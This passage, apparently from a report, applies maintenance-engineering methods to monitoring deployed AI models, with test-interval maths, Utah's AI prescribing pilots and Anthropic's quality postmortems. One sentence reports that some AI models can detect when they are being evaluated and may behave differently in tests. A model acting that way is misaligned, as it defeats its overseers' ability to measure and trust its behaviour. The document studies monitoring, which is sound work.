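The approximation works as long as failures are rare compared with tests. It carries over directly to step changes in an AI model, provided the customer deals with each change as soon as a test reveals it. At 0.86 changes a year, the rate of suspected changes in the log probability field study, it gives these results:

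| Time between tests | Share of time with an unnoticed change | Time per year |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 11% | 39 days |
| 1 month | 3.6% | 13 days |
| 1 week | 0.8% | 3 days |
| 1 day | 0.1% | 10 hours |
| 1 hour | 0.005% | 26 minutes |

An average rate can mislead an individual customer. At the three companies with the steadiest endpoints, which had 0.27 suspected changes a year, a customer who tested monthly would have an unnoticed change about 1.1 percent of the time. At the other seven, which had 1.08 a year, it would be 4.5 percent of the time. These rates probably leave out many small changes.

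An unnoticed change in a model can matter more than an unnoticed fault in a flood barrier. A broken barrier does harm only if a flood comes, but a change in a model in daily use affects every user from the first hour, so the damage grows with traffic as well as time.

### Balancing the cost of tests against the cost of delay

The same formula shows how often a test is worth its price. If each test costs c and an unnoticed change costs k per day, the total daily cost is

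c/τ + k × λτ/2

and the cheapest interval is

τ = √(2c ÷ (λk))

Suppose a test costs $20, mostly in staff time, and an unnoticed change costs the customer $100 a day. At 0.86 changes a year, or 0.00236 a day, the best interval between tests is √(40 ÷ 0.236) ≈ 13 days. The best interval is proportional to the square root of the test's cost, so cutting that cost a hundredfold, to 20 cents, would justify testing only ten times as often, or every 1.3 days.

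How often to run a cheap probe depends mostly on how well the customer controls false alarms. A one-letter probe costs so little that it could run almost constantly if false alarms cost nothing. But each check at three-sigma limits has a 0.27 percent chance of a false alarm. If someone spends $200 of working time investigating each false alarm, they add an average of 54 cents to the cost of every check, and the best interval is about two days. Stricter limits that cut false alarms a hundredfold would shorten the interval to about five hours, but they would also miss more of the small changes.

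### Changes that a test keeps missing

The table of unnoticed changes assumes perfect tests. If each test independently misses 10 percent of changes, some changes go unnoticed for one or more extra intervals, and the unnoticed share for monthly tests rises from 3.6 to about 4.4 percent. More frequent testing can easily offset this.

Repeating a test helps much less when the test can never detect certain changes. Suppose one change in ten has no effect on a particular probe. Those changes would remain undetected for about 4 percent of the first year on average, whether the customer sent the probe monthly or every minute, and they would accumulate in later years. Repetition helps more with machine faults because they tend to grow. Cavalcante and colleagues expect a test to misjudge a slightly leaking valve more often than a failed one, so a later test has a better chance of finding the fault.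 A small change to a model's weights stays the same size, so a customer needs a different test to find one that the probe misses.

Test conditions can also differ from real ones. Cavalcante and colleagues point out that a flood barrier may rise in a drill but fail in a flood. They note that backup power systems at the Fukushima nuclear plant would have passed regular tests, yet none supplied power when the flood came. Rao and colleagues mention AI models that can detect when someone is evaluating them, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests.

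Cavalcante and colleagues also found that replacing equipment at a set age can compensate for poor tests. An organization that runs its own model could do something similar by regularly reloading the weights, system prompt and serving software from a saved copy, though a customer who rents access to an endpoint could not. Reloading would undo any accidental change to those parts, even one that tests had missed.

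### Testing after every known update

Workshop participants also asked NIST whether the frequency of monitoring should depend on events, time, or "maybe both?" For AI models it should depend on both, because only some changes have a known date.

Suppose the customer tests monthly and the provider announces half of its changes. If the customer also tests on the day of each announcement, only unannounced changes can go unnoticed for long. The unnoticed share falls from 3.6 to 1.8 percent, the same as if the customer tested twice a month. If the provider makes the new version available in advance, the customer can test it before any users depend on it.

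After an announced update, the customer should run the full set of baseline questions, since a one-letter probe would only confirm the change. It is worth repeating the run a week or two later, because the provider may move traffic to the new version gradually, and an early test may reach the old one.

Operators make many changes themselves, so they can run the tests before a change goes live, such as a rewritten system prompt or a new tool. They can also run the tests before giving the model a new group of users or a new task, even if the deployed system stays the same.

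Testing on a schedule is still necessary for changes that nobody announces.

Rao and colleagues also quote a question about whether testing a model should stop once more powerful models are available. Maintenance practice suggests that testing should continue as long as people still use the old model, just as a factory that buys a better pump keeps inspecting the old one until it leaves service.

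### Age exploration

Engineers who don't know how long a part will last can start with a short inspection interval and lengthen it as evidence accumulates, a practice known as age exploration. Nowlan and Heap included it in their 1978 approach to airline maintenance.

Suppose an airline opens 30 hydraulic pumps after 1,000 hours of use and finds no wear in any of them. If 10 percent of pumps were worn by that age, the chance of finding 30 clean ones would be about 4 percent (0.9³⁰), so the airline can be fairly confident that the true share is lower. It still doesn't know how many would be worn at 1,500 hours, so it runs a few pumps that long and opens them before it extends the inspection interval for the rest.

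Facilities may also lengthen inspection intervals to save money. In NASA's guide, those under heavy budget pressure apply age exploration to all maintenance tasks, may use an "intuitive" version of it where no regulation applies, and take condition measurements less often. An interval lengthened to save money has weaker support than one lengthened because the inspected parts were sound.

### Utah's AI prescribing pilot

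In the fall of 2026, Utah began a pilot that loosens human review of an AI system in a similar way. As Bruce (2026), in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, reports, the state approved an AI from the company Nolla Health to write initial acne prescriptions, with three stages of physician review. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives the details:

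| Stage | Physician review |
|---|---|
| First 100 patients | A physician approves every prescription before the patient receives it |
| Next stage, covering 500 patients | The AI issues prescriptions itself, and a physician reviews them afterward, every day |
| Final stage | Physicians review a sample each week |

Even a perfect record in the first two stages would rule out common errors much better than rare ones. If 3 percent of prescriptions were harmful, there would still be about a 5 percent chance that 100 in a row would be harmless. The chance would be the same for 500 in a row if 0.6 percent were harmful. The treatment restrictions limit the damage a rare error could do, because the AI can select only from preapproved topical options and does not handle severe acne.

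The number of patients shows how much evidence there is, but not whether it is favorable. Nolla says clinicians agreed with more than 96 percent of its AI's recommendations in real cases, so physicians might disagree with three or four of the first 100 prescriptions. Someone has to decide in advance how many disagreements would be too many.

The Utah Department of Commerce describes such a rule for another pilot, in which an AI from the company Legion renews psychiatric medications. Physicians must agree with more than 98 percent of its first 250 decisions, which they review in advance, and more than 99 percent of the next 1,000, which they review afterward. Review then drops to random monthly samples. An AI with a true agreement rate of 97 percent would still pass the first stage about 13 percent of the time. The second stage is much harder to pass by luck, since an AI with a true rate of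 98 percent would do so only about once in 200 attempts.

Review doesn't always loosen quickly. After about three months, Utah's earlier pilot with the company Doctronic was still in its first phase, with a licensed practitioner authorizing every prescription renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The state had received no reports of serious safety incidents but wanted more time before drawing firm conclusions. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the state's medical licensing board called for the pilot's immediate suspension in April 2026.

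Doctronic plans to check 10 percent of cases in its second phase. At that rate, the first wrong decision to turn up in a sample would be, on average, the tenth one made, whatever the error rate. Age exploration usually lengthens the time between inspections of the same part, and a later inspection can still find damage that an earlier one missed, but a prescription left out of the sample may never be checked.

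The larger difference is that evidence about a machine part remains useful while its design stays the same. If an airline installed a redesigned pump, its engineers would not assume that the old inspection results applied to it. Nolla's first 600 patients likewise provide evidence about the version of the AI that treated them. If Nolla's deployed system changed as often as the endpoints in the field study, it would have about a 58 percent chance of changing at least once during the 12-month pilot. After a major update, the AI should return to the first stage, or at least to daily review. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) lets the parties amend the safety protocol in writing, so they could add such a rule if the protocol lacks one.

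### Whether the law sets an interval

Utah can waive its own rules for a pilot, but not federal ones. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that Nolla's AI might count as a medical device, which would raise the question of whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed to review it before the pilot began.

FDA review might not bring a fixed testing schedule. In non-binding draft guidance from January 2025, the agency encouraged makers of AI devices to plan how they would monitor performance after release, but it set no general monitoring interval.

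Article 72 of the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to collect and analyze data on the systems' performance throughout their lifetime. Providers must have a monitoring plan, and the monitoring must be proportionate to the technology and its risks, but the article doesn't set a testing frequency.

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* describes a deal under which they apply from December 2, 2027 to systems with high-risk uses such as employment and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to safety components of regulated products. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* confirms the 2028 date in the final law. But the policy tracker Digital Policy Alert lists the post-market monitoring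 obligations as in force since August 2, 2026. Because Article 72 covers only high-risk systems, it may have little practical effect until the later dates. Even then, a provider that tests monthly and one that tests hourly could both comply if each can show that its plan suits the risk.

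## Predicting remaining useful life

An inspection shows a machine's condition on one day. To order a part and book a crew in time, an engineer also has to estimate the remaining useful life, which Javed, Gouriveau and Zerhouni, in *State of the art and taxonomy of prognostics approaches*, write as

remaining useful life = t_f − t_c

Here t_c is the current time and t_f is the time of failure. Nobody knows t_f exactly, so a good prediction gives a range as well as a single estimate. The prediction is useful only if there is enough time left to decide on a repair, schedule it and carry it out.

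Engineers can estimate t_f from a physical law of damage, from the trend in a machine's own readings, or from the records of many similar machines that ran until they failed.

### Physical laws of damage

A fatigue crack grows slightly each time the load on a part rises and falls. Paris' law, a standard formula for this growth, is

da/dN = C × (ΔK)^m

where a is the length of the crack, N is the number of load cycles, and C and m depend on the material. ΔK measures how much the stress at the crack's tip varies during a cycle. It is proportional to the variation in load and to the square root of the crack's length.

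For many steels m is about 3, so the crack grows faster as it lengthens. If the crack takes 100,000 cycles to grow from 1 to 2 millimeters, it takes about 71,000 more to reach 4 millimeters and another 50,000 to reach 8. An engineer who drew a straight line through the first two measurements would predict 600,000 cycles for the growth from 2 to 8 millimeters, about five times the true figure.

Remaining life also depends on future use. If the load variation is 10 percent larger, the crack grows a third faster (1.1³ ≈ 1.33), which cuts the remaining cycles by a quarter. Salinas-Camus, Goebel and Eleftheroglou (2025) add in *A comprehensive review and evaluation framework for data-driven prognostics* that physical models are hard to validate and that they apply to single components, not whole systems.

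Deployed AI models have no comparable law, because nothing in the weights determines how the outside world will change.

### Trends carried forward to a threshold

An engineer who has no physical law for how damage grows can fit a line to past readings and extend it to the failure threshold, as in the example pump's four-month projection. Jarosz, Zagorowska and Baranowski (2025) explain in *Recent advances in data-driven methods for degradation modelling across applications* that ordinary linear regression assumes a straight-line relationship and independent errors with constant scatter. The straight-line assumption fails when damage accelerates.

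A Wiener process gives a range instead of a single date. It treats the reading as a steady drift μ plus random steps with standard deviation σ. If the reading is a distance d below the threshold, the time to reach it has

mean = d/μ

variance = dσ²/μ³

For the pump, d is 0.20 − 0.14 = 0.06 inches per second and μ is 0.015 a month. If the random monthly steps have a standard deviation of 0.01, the mean remaining life is four months and its standard deviation is √(0.06 × 0.01² ÷ 0.015³) ≈ 1.3 months. The pump could easily fail a month early or late even if the engineer knew the drift exactly. For damage that can't reverse, such as wear, engineers may prefer a gamma process, which allows only upward steps.

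The ranges can be too wide to help much. Salinas-Camus and colleagues describe a prediction that a turbofan engine had about 200 cycles left. The prediction was close to the truth, but its confidence interval ran from 80 to 300 cycles, so a cautious airline would have had to plan around 80.

### NASA's simulated turbofan engines

With enough complete histories, an engineer can train a machine learning model to predict failure. *A Survey of Predictive Maintenance Methods* describes the usual procedure. The engineer cuts each machine's sensor readings into overlapping windows and trains the model to use each window to predict the time left before failure. Some other models forecast the sensor readings and apply a threshold to the forecast, while others estimate the chance of failure within a fixed period.

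Complete run-to-failure histories are scarce because safety-critical equipment rarely fails and owners often keep their data private, so NASA simulated them. In *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation*, Saxena, Goebel and colleagues gave each simulated engine a random amount of initial wear, then made the flow and efficiency of its parts worsen exponentially at random rates below an upper limit.

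The resulting collection, C-MAPSS, has four datasets, each with 100 or more engine histories for training. It became the field's standard test. *Performance Benchmarking and Analysis of Prognostic Methods* reports that more than seventy publications used it, but that many users misunderstood how the datasets were related, which made their results hard to compare. *Run to Failure Simulation Under Real Flight Conditions Dataset* (Fink, 2020) describes a newer version that uses flight conditions recorded aboard a commercial jet and links each engine's wear to how it was operated.

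### Scoring a prediction

The simplest score is the root mean square error, a typical size of error that treats early and late predictions alike. Maintenance engineers prefer early ones, since a late prediction can mean a breakdown. A common score for the NASA data, from a 2008 competition, therefore penalizes lateness more. If d is the predicted life minus the actual life, in cycles, the penalty is

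early (d < 0): e^(−d/13) − 1

late (d ≥ 0): e^(d/10) − 1

The penalty is 3.7 points for a prediction 20 cycles early, 6.4 for one 20 cycles late, and 147 for one 50 cycles late. That last penalty is larger than the total for twenty predictions that are each 20 cycles late, so a single large error can decide the ranking.

A separate score measures how good the range is. A 95 percent range should contain the true value about 95 percent of the time, and among ranges that do, narrower is better. *Integrating Survival-Based Aging Models with Data-Driven RUL Prognostics* (Srinivasan, Andresen and colleagues, 2026) reports both kinds of score for three of the newer NASA datasets, with 14 test engines in all. The table lists the results for the three datasets in order.

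| Prediction based on | Typical error, in flights | True values inside the 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Age only | 7.0, 9.2, 9.3 | 100%, 100%, 100% |
| Sensors only | 8.7, 8.0, 17.3 | 80%, 89%, 85% |
| Both | 6.1, 7.3, 9.2 | 86%, 95%, 95% |

The age-only ranges always contained the true value because they were wide. Sensors helped most near the end of an engine's life, when damage was visible, so the combined method relied on age at first and on sensors later.

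Age alone predicted remaining life better than the sensor data did on two of the three datasets. This is odd given that most airline equipment showed no wear-out age, and it probably happened because simulated engines wear out more regularly than real ones. Srinivasan and colleagues warn that repairs, faulty sensors and missing data make real fleets more variable, so an airline would probably see larger prediction errors than these.

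### Use outside the laboratory

Recent reviews give little reason to expect such accuracy in a factory. Salinas-Camus and colleagues found that most papers using C-MAPSS tested only its first dataset, which has one operating condition and one type of fault. Many machine learning studies gave the predicted remaining life as a single number with no range. Machine learning models tend to make larger errors when operating conditions differ from those in training. Most aviation data comes from healthy equipment. Statistical models need less data, and one study trained its model on only eight histories of composite test pieces.

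In 2017, Javed and colleagues reported a lack of success stories about complete prediction systems in real applications. The 2025 review still lists scarce data, changing conditions and poorly measured uncertainty as open problems. The evidence that failure dates can be predicted is therefore much weaker than the Navy's evidence that faults can be detected.

### Four months left for an AI model

The trend method is easy to apply to an AI model. Suppose a hospital's model is 89.6 percent accurate, must stay at or above 88 percent, and has been losing 0.4 percentage points a month. The time left is

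(89.6 − 88) ÷ 0.4 = 4 months

If the true decline is between 0.25 and 0.55 points a month, the time left is between 2.9 and 6.4 months. A cautious hospital would plan around 2.9 months and subtract the time it needs to train and test a replacement.

The hospital would need about 12 monthly checks of 900 labeled cases each, with a steady decline all year, to get even that range. With only six checks, the decline could be anywhere from zero to 0.86 points a month, and the faster rate would leave less than two months of useful life. The calculation also assumes the current accuracy is exact, but an error of one point would move the forecast by two and a half months.

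### Changes that make the forecast worthless

A crack in a machine part remains from one day to the next, so the part's history helps predict its future condition. An AI model's history is useful for prediction only while the model and its surroundings keep changing in the same way.

If the supplier replaces the hospital's model after one month, the four-month forecast no longer applies. The new version might be 91 percent accurate or already below the 88 percent minimum, and nobody knows how fast it will decline. If the supplier makes changes at the average rate in the log probability field study, 0.86 a year, the chance of at least one within four months is 1 − e^(−0.86 × 4/12) ≈ 25 percent.

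A change in the world can do the same. If the hospital starts recording diagnoses differently, accuracy might fall to 84 percent overnight, and the 12 earlier checks would have shown no sign of it.

*Prepared for the Unknown* (2025) reports this kind of behavior in models that forecast computers' processor and memory use. Errors stayed fairly constant in most of the 16 series studied but rose suddenly in some. One machine's error jumped in the first weeks, and then its data became similar to the training data again. A trend line fitted before the jump would have missed it, and one fitted during the jump would have predicted a failure that didn't last.

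*From Network Experience to Subscriber Retention* (2026) describes a similar problem in a model that predicts which mobile customers will leave. The model met its targets for up to five months. Then its precision (the share of flagged customers who actually left) fell sharply, and the population stability index did not explain the drop.

### Research on when to retrain

An organization that can't trust a failure date can still ask whether retraining now is worth the cost. *When to retrain a machine learning model* defines the total cost, in simplified form, as

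α × number of retrainings + sum of the error rates in each period

where α is the cost of one retraining divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong. Suppose the current model would make errors on 12, 14 and 16 percent of cases over the next three periods, and a new one on 8, 10 and 12 percent. Retraining avoids 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.12 in errors, so it is worthwhile if α is 0.10 but not if α is 0.20.

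Those future error rates are unknown, so the method forecasts them with a simple regression based on how earlier models performed on later data. The regression's inputs include when each model was trained, when it was tested and how much the data had shifted. The method then compares pessimistic estimates, at the 95th percentile, of the cost of retraining and the cost of waiting.

The researchers tested the method on five real datasets, including electricity prices, flight delays and wildlife photographs, and on two artificial ones. Across a range of retraining costs, it had the lowest overall cost on six of the seven. Its costs were 2 to 19 percent lower than those of a fixed schedule chosen from past data. When retraining cost little, the method retrained the electricity model 2.5 times on average and reached 75 percent accuracy, while the fixed schedule retrained it once and reached 69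 percent. A schedule chosen with perfect knowledge of the future would have retrained it 5.6 times on average and reached 83 percent, so better forecasts could improve accuracy considerably.

Newer results are more favorable to fixed schedules. In *When to Retrain*, Dasari (2026) compared a schedule with two kinds of trigger in 3,933 simulation runs, each with a limited number of retrainings. The triggers were an error rate above a set limit and an alarm from ADWIN, a drift detector that looks for a change in the average error. The table shows accuracy on artificial data after the drift, for models that were not updated between retrainings.

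| How the data changed | Fixed schedule | Error limit | ADWIN | Never retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suddenly | 70.3% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 48.9% |
| Gradually | 71.2% | 61.4% | 55.2% | 50.1% |
| Back and forth | 56.0% | 60.1% | 57.8% | 52.5% |

The schedule also did best on two real tasks, detecting network intrusions and predicting loan defaults. The triggers did better when the data switched back and forth, but that difference could be due to chance.

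The error limit did badly largely because Dasari set it too close to the model's usual error rate. That rate was 23.8 percent, and the limit triggered retraining when the average over 200 predictions passed 27 percent. Chance alone gives such an average a standard deviation of about 3 points, so the limit was only about one standard deviation above normal. When new models could be deployed quickly, the limit triggered an average of 11.7 retrainings before the data changed and none afterward. Slow deployment blocked many of the early retrainings, and accuracy after a sudden change then rose from 49.3 to 71.7 percent, about as good as with the schedule. ADWIN, by contrast, often missed gradual changes.

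These results count more against badly set alarms than against triggers in general. *When to retrain a machine learning model* found that one version of ADWIN was cheaper than the fixed schedule on six of the seven datasets.

Scheduled retraining can also fail when the interval is shorter than the time each retraining takes. In Dasari's simulation, a new retraining could not start until the last one had finished, so when training and deployment took 520 steps and retraining was scheduled every 500, the system skipped every other retraining.

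Dasari also tested models that updated themselves slightly after every labeled example. For these, no schedule or trigger for full retraining was meaningfully better than never doing it. That finding covers only simple linear models that receive the correct answers immediately.

Several studies suggest that organizations can retrain less often than they do. In *On the retraining frequency of global models in retail demand forecasting* (2025), less frequent retraining did not make forecasts less accurate. *Analyzing the retraining frequency of global forecasting models* (2025) reports possible savings in computing costs of up to 75 percent. When computing power is the main constraint, the policy in *RCCDA* (Piaseczny and Shisher, 2025) uses the model's past errors to decide when to update it, while staying within a fixed budget. The policy was more accurate than the alternatives on four datasets.

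Saving on retraining can make predictions worse. *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) uses 1.35 million loans to compare yearly retraining with a policy that retrained the model once in nine years and adjusted its probabilities twice. The second policy cost 73 percent less, assuming that a retraining costs five times as much as an adjustment. It kept about three-fifths of yearly retraining's improvement in AUC over a model that never changed. But the researchers chose the policy's thresholds using the same nine years, so a lender starting in 2010 could not have known them.

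### Warnings that remove their own evidence

An engineer who replaces a part because of a warning never finds out when it would have failed, so they can't check the prediction and use the result to improve the next one. Maintenance engineers call this Resnikoff's conundrum, after the mathematician Howard Resnikoff, who described it in the 1970s. A good maintenance program prevents the failures that matter most, so it has the least data about them. Javed and colleagues make the related point that some equipment is too critical to run to failure.

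Suppose 100 bearings enter their third year of service. A crew replaces 20 of them after vibration alarms, and 4 others fail without warning. Without the replacements, between 4 and 24 bearings would have failed that year, depending on how many of the alarms were correct, but the crew records 4 failures regardless.

Opening the replaced bearings shows which were damaged, but not how long they would have lasted. Statistical methods can use data from parts removed before they failed, but the standard methods assume that removal was unrelated to how close a part was to failure. Crews who act on warnings remove the weakest parts first, so these methods overestimate how long parts last. An engineer can run the removed bearings to failure on a test rig, although the loads there may differ from those in service.

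Medical predictions have the same problem. Suppose a hospital treats only patients whose predicted risk of a serious infection is above 30 percent, and its model correctly gives each of 100 patients a 40 percent risk. Doctors treat all of them, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 become ill. The model now seems to have overstated the risk by a factor of two. If the hospital retrains it on these records without accounting for the treatment, the new model will give similar patients a 20 percent risk. The hospital will then stop treating them, and 40 in every 100 will become ill.

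Acting on a prediction can also make it look right. If doctors withdraw intensive care because a model predicts that a patient will die, and the patient then dies, the prediction counts as correct even if the patient could have survived. Rahman and Tabassum list such feedback from model-driven decisions among the reasons data change over time.

The cleanest remedy is to ignore the prediction for a random group of cases and see what happens. It may be acceptable to withhold a discount from mobile customers who seem likely to leave, but not to withhold an effective treatment from patients. A hospital can instead record who was treated and estimate what would have happened without treatment, which requires assumptions about how doctors chose whom to treat.

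Resnikoff's conundrum is easier to avoid when the part being replaced is the AI model itself. A mechanic can't leave a worn bearing in the pump after replacing it, but a hospital can keep running the old model in the background on the same patients, without showing anyone its answers. If the hospital retrains after three months because the old model was forecast to fall below 88 percent in four, it can still see when that happens. This works only if treatment doesn't distort the outcomes used to score the old model. Customers who use a model through an endpoint can't do this once the provider withdraws the old version.

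### Models for which a forecast is defensible

The best candidates for estimating remaining useful life are narrow prediction models that an organization runs itself, such as an airline's model for predicting flight delays. The airline learns the correct answers within a day, decides when to update the model, and can measure thousands of cases a month. The model's predictions have little effect on whether the flights are late.

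Before relying on a forecast, the airline should test the method on its past records. It can use only the data up to some earlier date, predict when accuracy would fall below the minimum, and compare the prediction with what happened. If the method's 95 percent ranges contain the true date much less than 95 percent of the time, they are too narrow. The airline should also discard the current forecast after any update or sudden change and start again with new data.

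An agent that loses facts from its memory as sessions accumulate may be another candidate, because its decline comes from use. The operator would have to keep the model and the memory system fixed and plot accuracy against the number of sessions rather than the date.

A forecast of remaining useful life is harder to defend for a model that predicts one-year survival, because the outcomes are known only after a year and treatment changes them. It is hardest to defend for a general-purpose language model that customers use through another company's API, because they have no single score to forecast and the provider can replace the model at any time. These customers are better off testing the model regularly.

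## From alarm to cause and repair

When a regular test or an alarm shows that something has changed, maintenance engineers narrow down the cause in stages before they take anything apart.

### How an engineer confirms a fault

Suppose the example pump sets off its alarm and the spectrum has a peak at the outer-race frequency of one bearing. That points to a damaged race, but the lathe's peaks were misleading, so a second kind of measurement is worthwhile. NASA lists the measurements that can confirm each finding. For a suspected bearing, the engineer can check the oil for metal particles. In most cases these build up before the vibration becomes significant, so clean oil would be a reason to doubt the diagnosis. If the bearing is also hot, it is probably about to fail.

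Other tests separate faults that cause similar vibration. A vibration's phase (its timing relative to a fixed point) stays steady if a rotor is unbalanced or two shafts are misaligned, but varies if a part is loose. The engineer can also cut the power and let the machine coast. Vibration from the motor's magnetic field stops at once, while vibration from an unbalanced rotor fades as the machine slows.

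The engineer next compares the machine with a sister machine, one of the same type doing the same job. If the pump beside it vibrates just as much, the cause may be their shared pipework. NASA applies this comparison to banks of backup batteries. Each battery's impedance, its resistance to alternating current, should be within 5 percent of its own last reading and within 10 percent of the others. Suppose one battery reads 5.6 milliohms, up from 5.5, while the rest read 5.0. It has barely changed, but it is 12 percent above the others, so it may have been deteriorating slowly or have been faulty from the start. If every battery had gone from 5.0 to 5.4, the engineer would look for a shared cause, such as room temperature.

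Opening the machine, which shows whether the diagnosis was right, comes last because it stops production and disturbs working parts.

### The same steps for a model

Suppose an airline runs an open-weight model on its own servers to answer customers' questions. It tests the model every week on 900 stored questions, and one week the score drops from 90 to 84 percent. Chance would very rarely cause a drop that large.

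The airline first replays the same questions to check that the drop is real and lasting. If customers were complaining but the score was still 90 percent, the airline would look for data drift, concept drift, or a fault that its questions don't cover.

A stored copy of the earlier version can take the place of the sister machine. If the old version now scores 84 percent too, the cause is something both versions share, such as a search tool or the model that grades the answers. If it still scores 90 percent, the cause is something that changed between versions. A mechanic's comparison is less exact, because two pumps of the same type always differ slightly.

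The airline then changes one part of the old version at a time. In this example, the weights and tools are the same in both versions.

| Setup | Score |
|---|---|
| Old version | 90% |
| Old version with the new system prompt | 90% |
| Old version with the new serving software | 85% |
| Old version on the new chips | 89% |
| New version | 84% |

The serving software is the most likely cause. To confirm this, the airline puts the old software back into the new version of the system and checks that the score recovers. This reverse test matters because some changes cause harm only in combination. Testing every combination would also reveal such interactions, but there are 32 combinations of five parts with two versions each.

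Varying the inputs narrows the search further. If accuracy fell from 90 to 70 percent on long questions but stayed the same on short ones, engineers would start with the code that handles long inputs. They can also test the update's changes, halving the number of suspects each time. If the update contains 64 changes and only one is faulty, they install the first 32 and test again, and can find the faulty one in six tests.

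Each of those tests requires many answers when a fault is intermittent. If the faulty software spoils only 1 percent of answers, engineers must check about 300 to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05).

A customer renting access to an endpoint can rerun probes, vary the prompts and perhaps compare providers, but can't swap the provider's software or chips. Even providers can have trouble reconstructing what happened. Rao and colleagues list logs scattered across many machines as a barrier to monitoring.

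### Anthropic's three faults in 2025

Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of a search for the causes of faults in deployed AI models. It describes three overlapping faults that made some answers from Anthropic's Claude models worse in August and September 2025.

| Fault | Began | Models | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | August 5 | Sonnet 4 | From September 4, complete on September 18 |
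| Wrong settings on some chips | August 25 | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 28 for Opus, September 2 for Sonnet |
| Compiler bug affected the choice of words | August 25 or 26 (the post gives both) | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | September 4 for Haiku, September 12 for Opus |

The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic was preparing for inputs of up to a million tokens. It initially affected about 0.8 percent of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing, which spreads requests among servers, accidentally raised that share. It reached 16 percent in the worst hour, on August 31.

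These averages understate what some users experienced, because anyone whose request went to the wrong server was likely to have the next one sent there too. About 30 percent of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, during this period had at least one message misrouted. The problem was much rarer for customers who reached Claude through Amazon, where it peaked at 0.18 percent of requests, or through Google, where it stayed under 0.0004 percent.

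The second fault came from a configuration error on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. The error occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear, so an English answer might contain a Thai word or a program might have an obvious syntax error.

The third was harder to find. The serving software used a fast, approximate method to identify the most likely tokens before choosing one. A bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, sometimes made this method return completely wrong results.

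In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers noticed that the software sometimes dropped the most likely token, and they added a workaround. They later found that some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit, so different steps could rank different tokens as most likely. In August 2025 they fixed the mismatch and removed the workaround, which had also been accidentally hiding the compiler bug.

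### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Before releasing a change widely, Anthropic ran benchmarks and safety evaluations, had engineers try the model themselves, and released the change to a small group. None of these checks revealed the decline that users were reporting. Anthropic says this was mainly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake and because the company relied too much on noisy evaluations.

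Suppose Claude normally completes 90 percent of tasks correctly, but only 40 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, overall accuracy drops by 0.4 percentage points, and an evaluation would need about 50,000 scored tasks for that drop to equal three standard deviations of sampling noise. If 16 percent are misrouted, accuracy drops by 8 points and about 130 tasks are enough. By August 31, even a small evaluation could have detected a fault like this, provided it ran on the same servers as customers' requests. Anthropic has since promised to run quality evaluations continuously on its production systems.

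Privacy rules also slowed the search, because they limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a different criticism from Mike Hearn, a Hacker News commenter. He saw no sign of unit tests, which automatically check small pieces of code, and objected that Anthropic's remedy was just more evaluations. A unit test could have compared the approximate method's candidates directly with the correct ones, without scoring thousands of answers. But it might still have missed this bug, which appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations and could change when engineers turned on debugging tools.

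### How Anthropic separated the faults

Anthropic's public notices show the order in which it worked through the problems. In a notice reproduced in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), Anthropic attributed poor answers from Opus 4.1 between August 25 and 28 to a software rollout. It reversed the rollout for that model, then found that Opus 4 had the same fault.

On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025) described two more faults. One had affected only Sonnet 4, beginning on August 5 and worsening on August 29. The other had affected Haiku 3.5 and some Sonnet 4 requests since August 26. On September 12, Anthropic added Opus 3 to the models affected by the second fault, after noticing that users' complaints about Opus 3 matched it.

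The differences between models were useful evidence. Sonnet 4 may have had all three faults at once, so complaints about it were hard to trace to any one of them. Haiku 3.5 had only the compiler bug and Opus 4.1 only the wrong settings, so each showed one fault more clearly, as a sister machine might.

Engineers could not reproduce the compiler bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there anyway, much as a mechanic might replace a suspect part without finding any damage. This was a sensible precaution, but it remains unclear whether Sonnet 4 ever had the bug.

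### Claude Code in 2026

In April 2026, Anthropic traced another series of complaints to three changes in Claude Code and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives these details:

| Change | In effect | Purpose | Unwanted result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort reduced from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Shorter waits | Less capable answers |
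| Old reasoning deleted from sessions idle for over an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Faster, cheaper restarts | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| System prompt limited the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | Less wordy answers | Worse coding |

The first change was a deliberate trade-off. Anthropic's tests had correctly shown that answers would be slightly less capable and waits much shorter, but the company misjudged which mattered more to users. The second came from a programming error. The software should have deleted the old reasoning once, when the user returned, but it did so again at every turn for the rest of the session.

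The third change had passed several weeks of testing. Engineers found the problem only when they removed lines from the system prompt one at a time and used a wider set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop. Removing single lines from a prompt is the same method as swapping one part of the served system at a time.

Unlike the 2025 faults, which were in the systems that run the model, the 2026 faults were in the product built around it. They did not affect Anthropic's API, so a one-letter probe sent there every hour would have missed them. A probe would have had to go through Claude Code to detect them, and to detect the deleted reasoning it would also have had to resume a session left idle for more than an hour.

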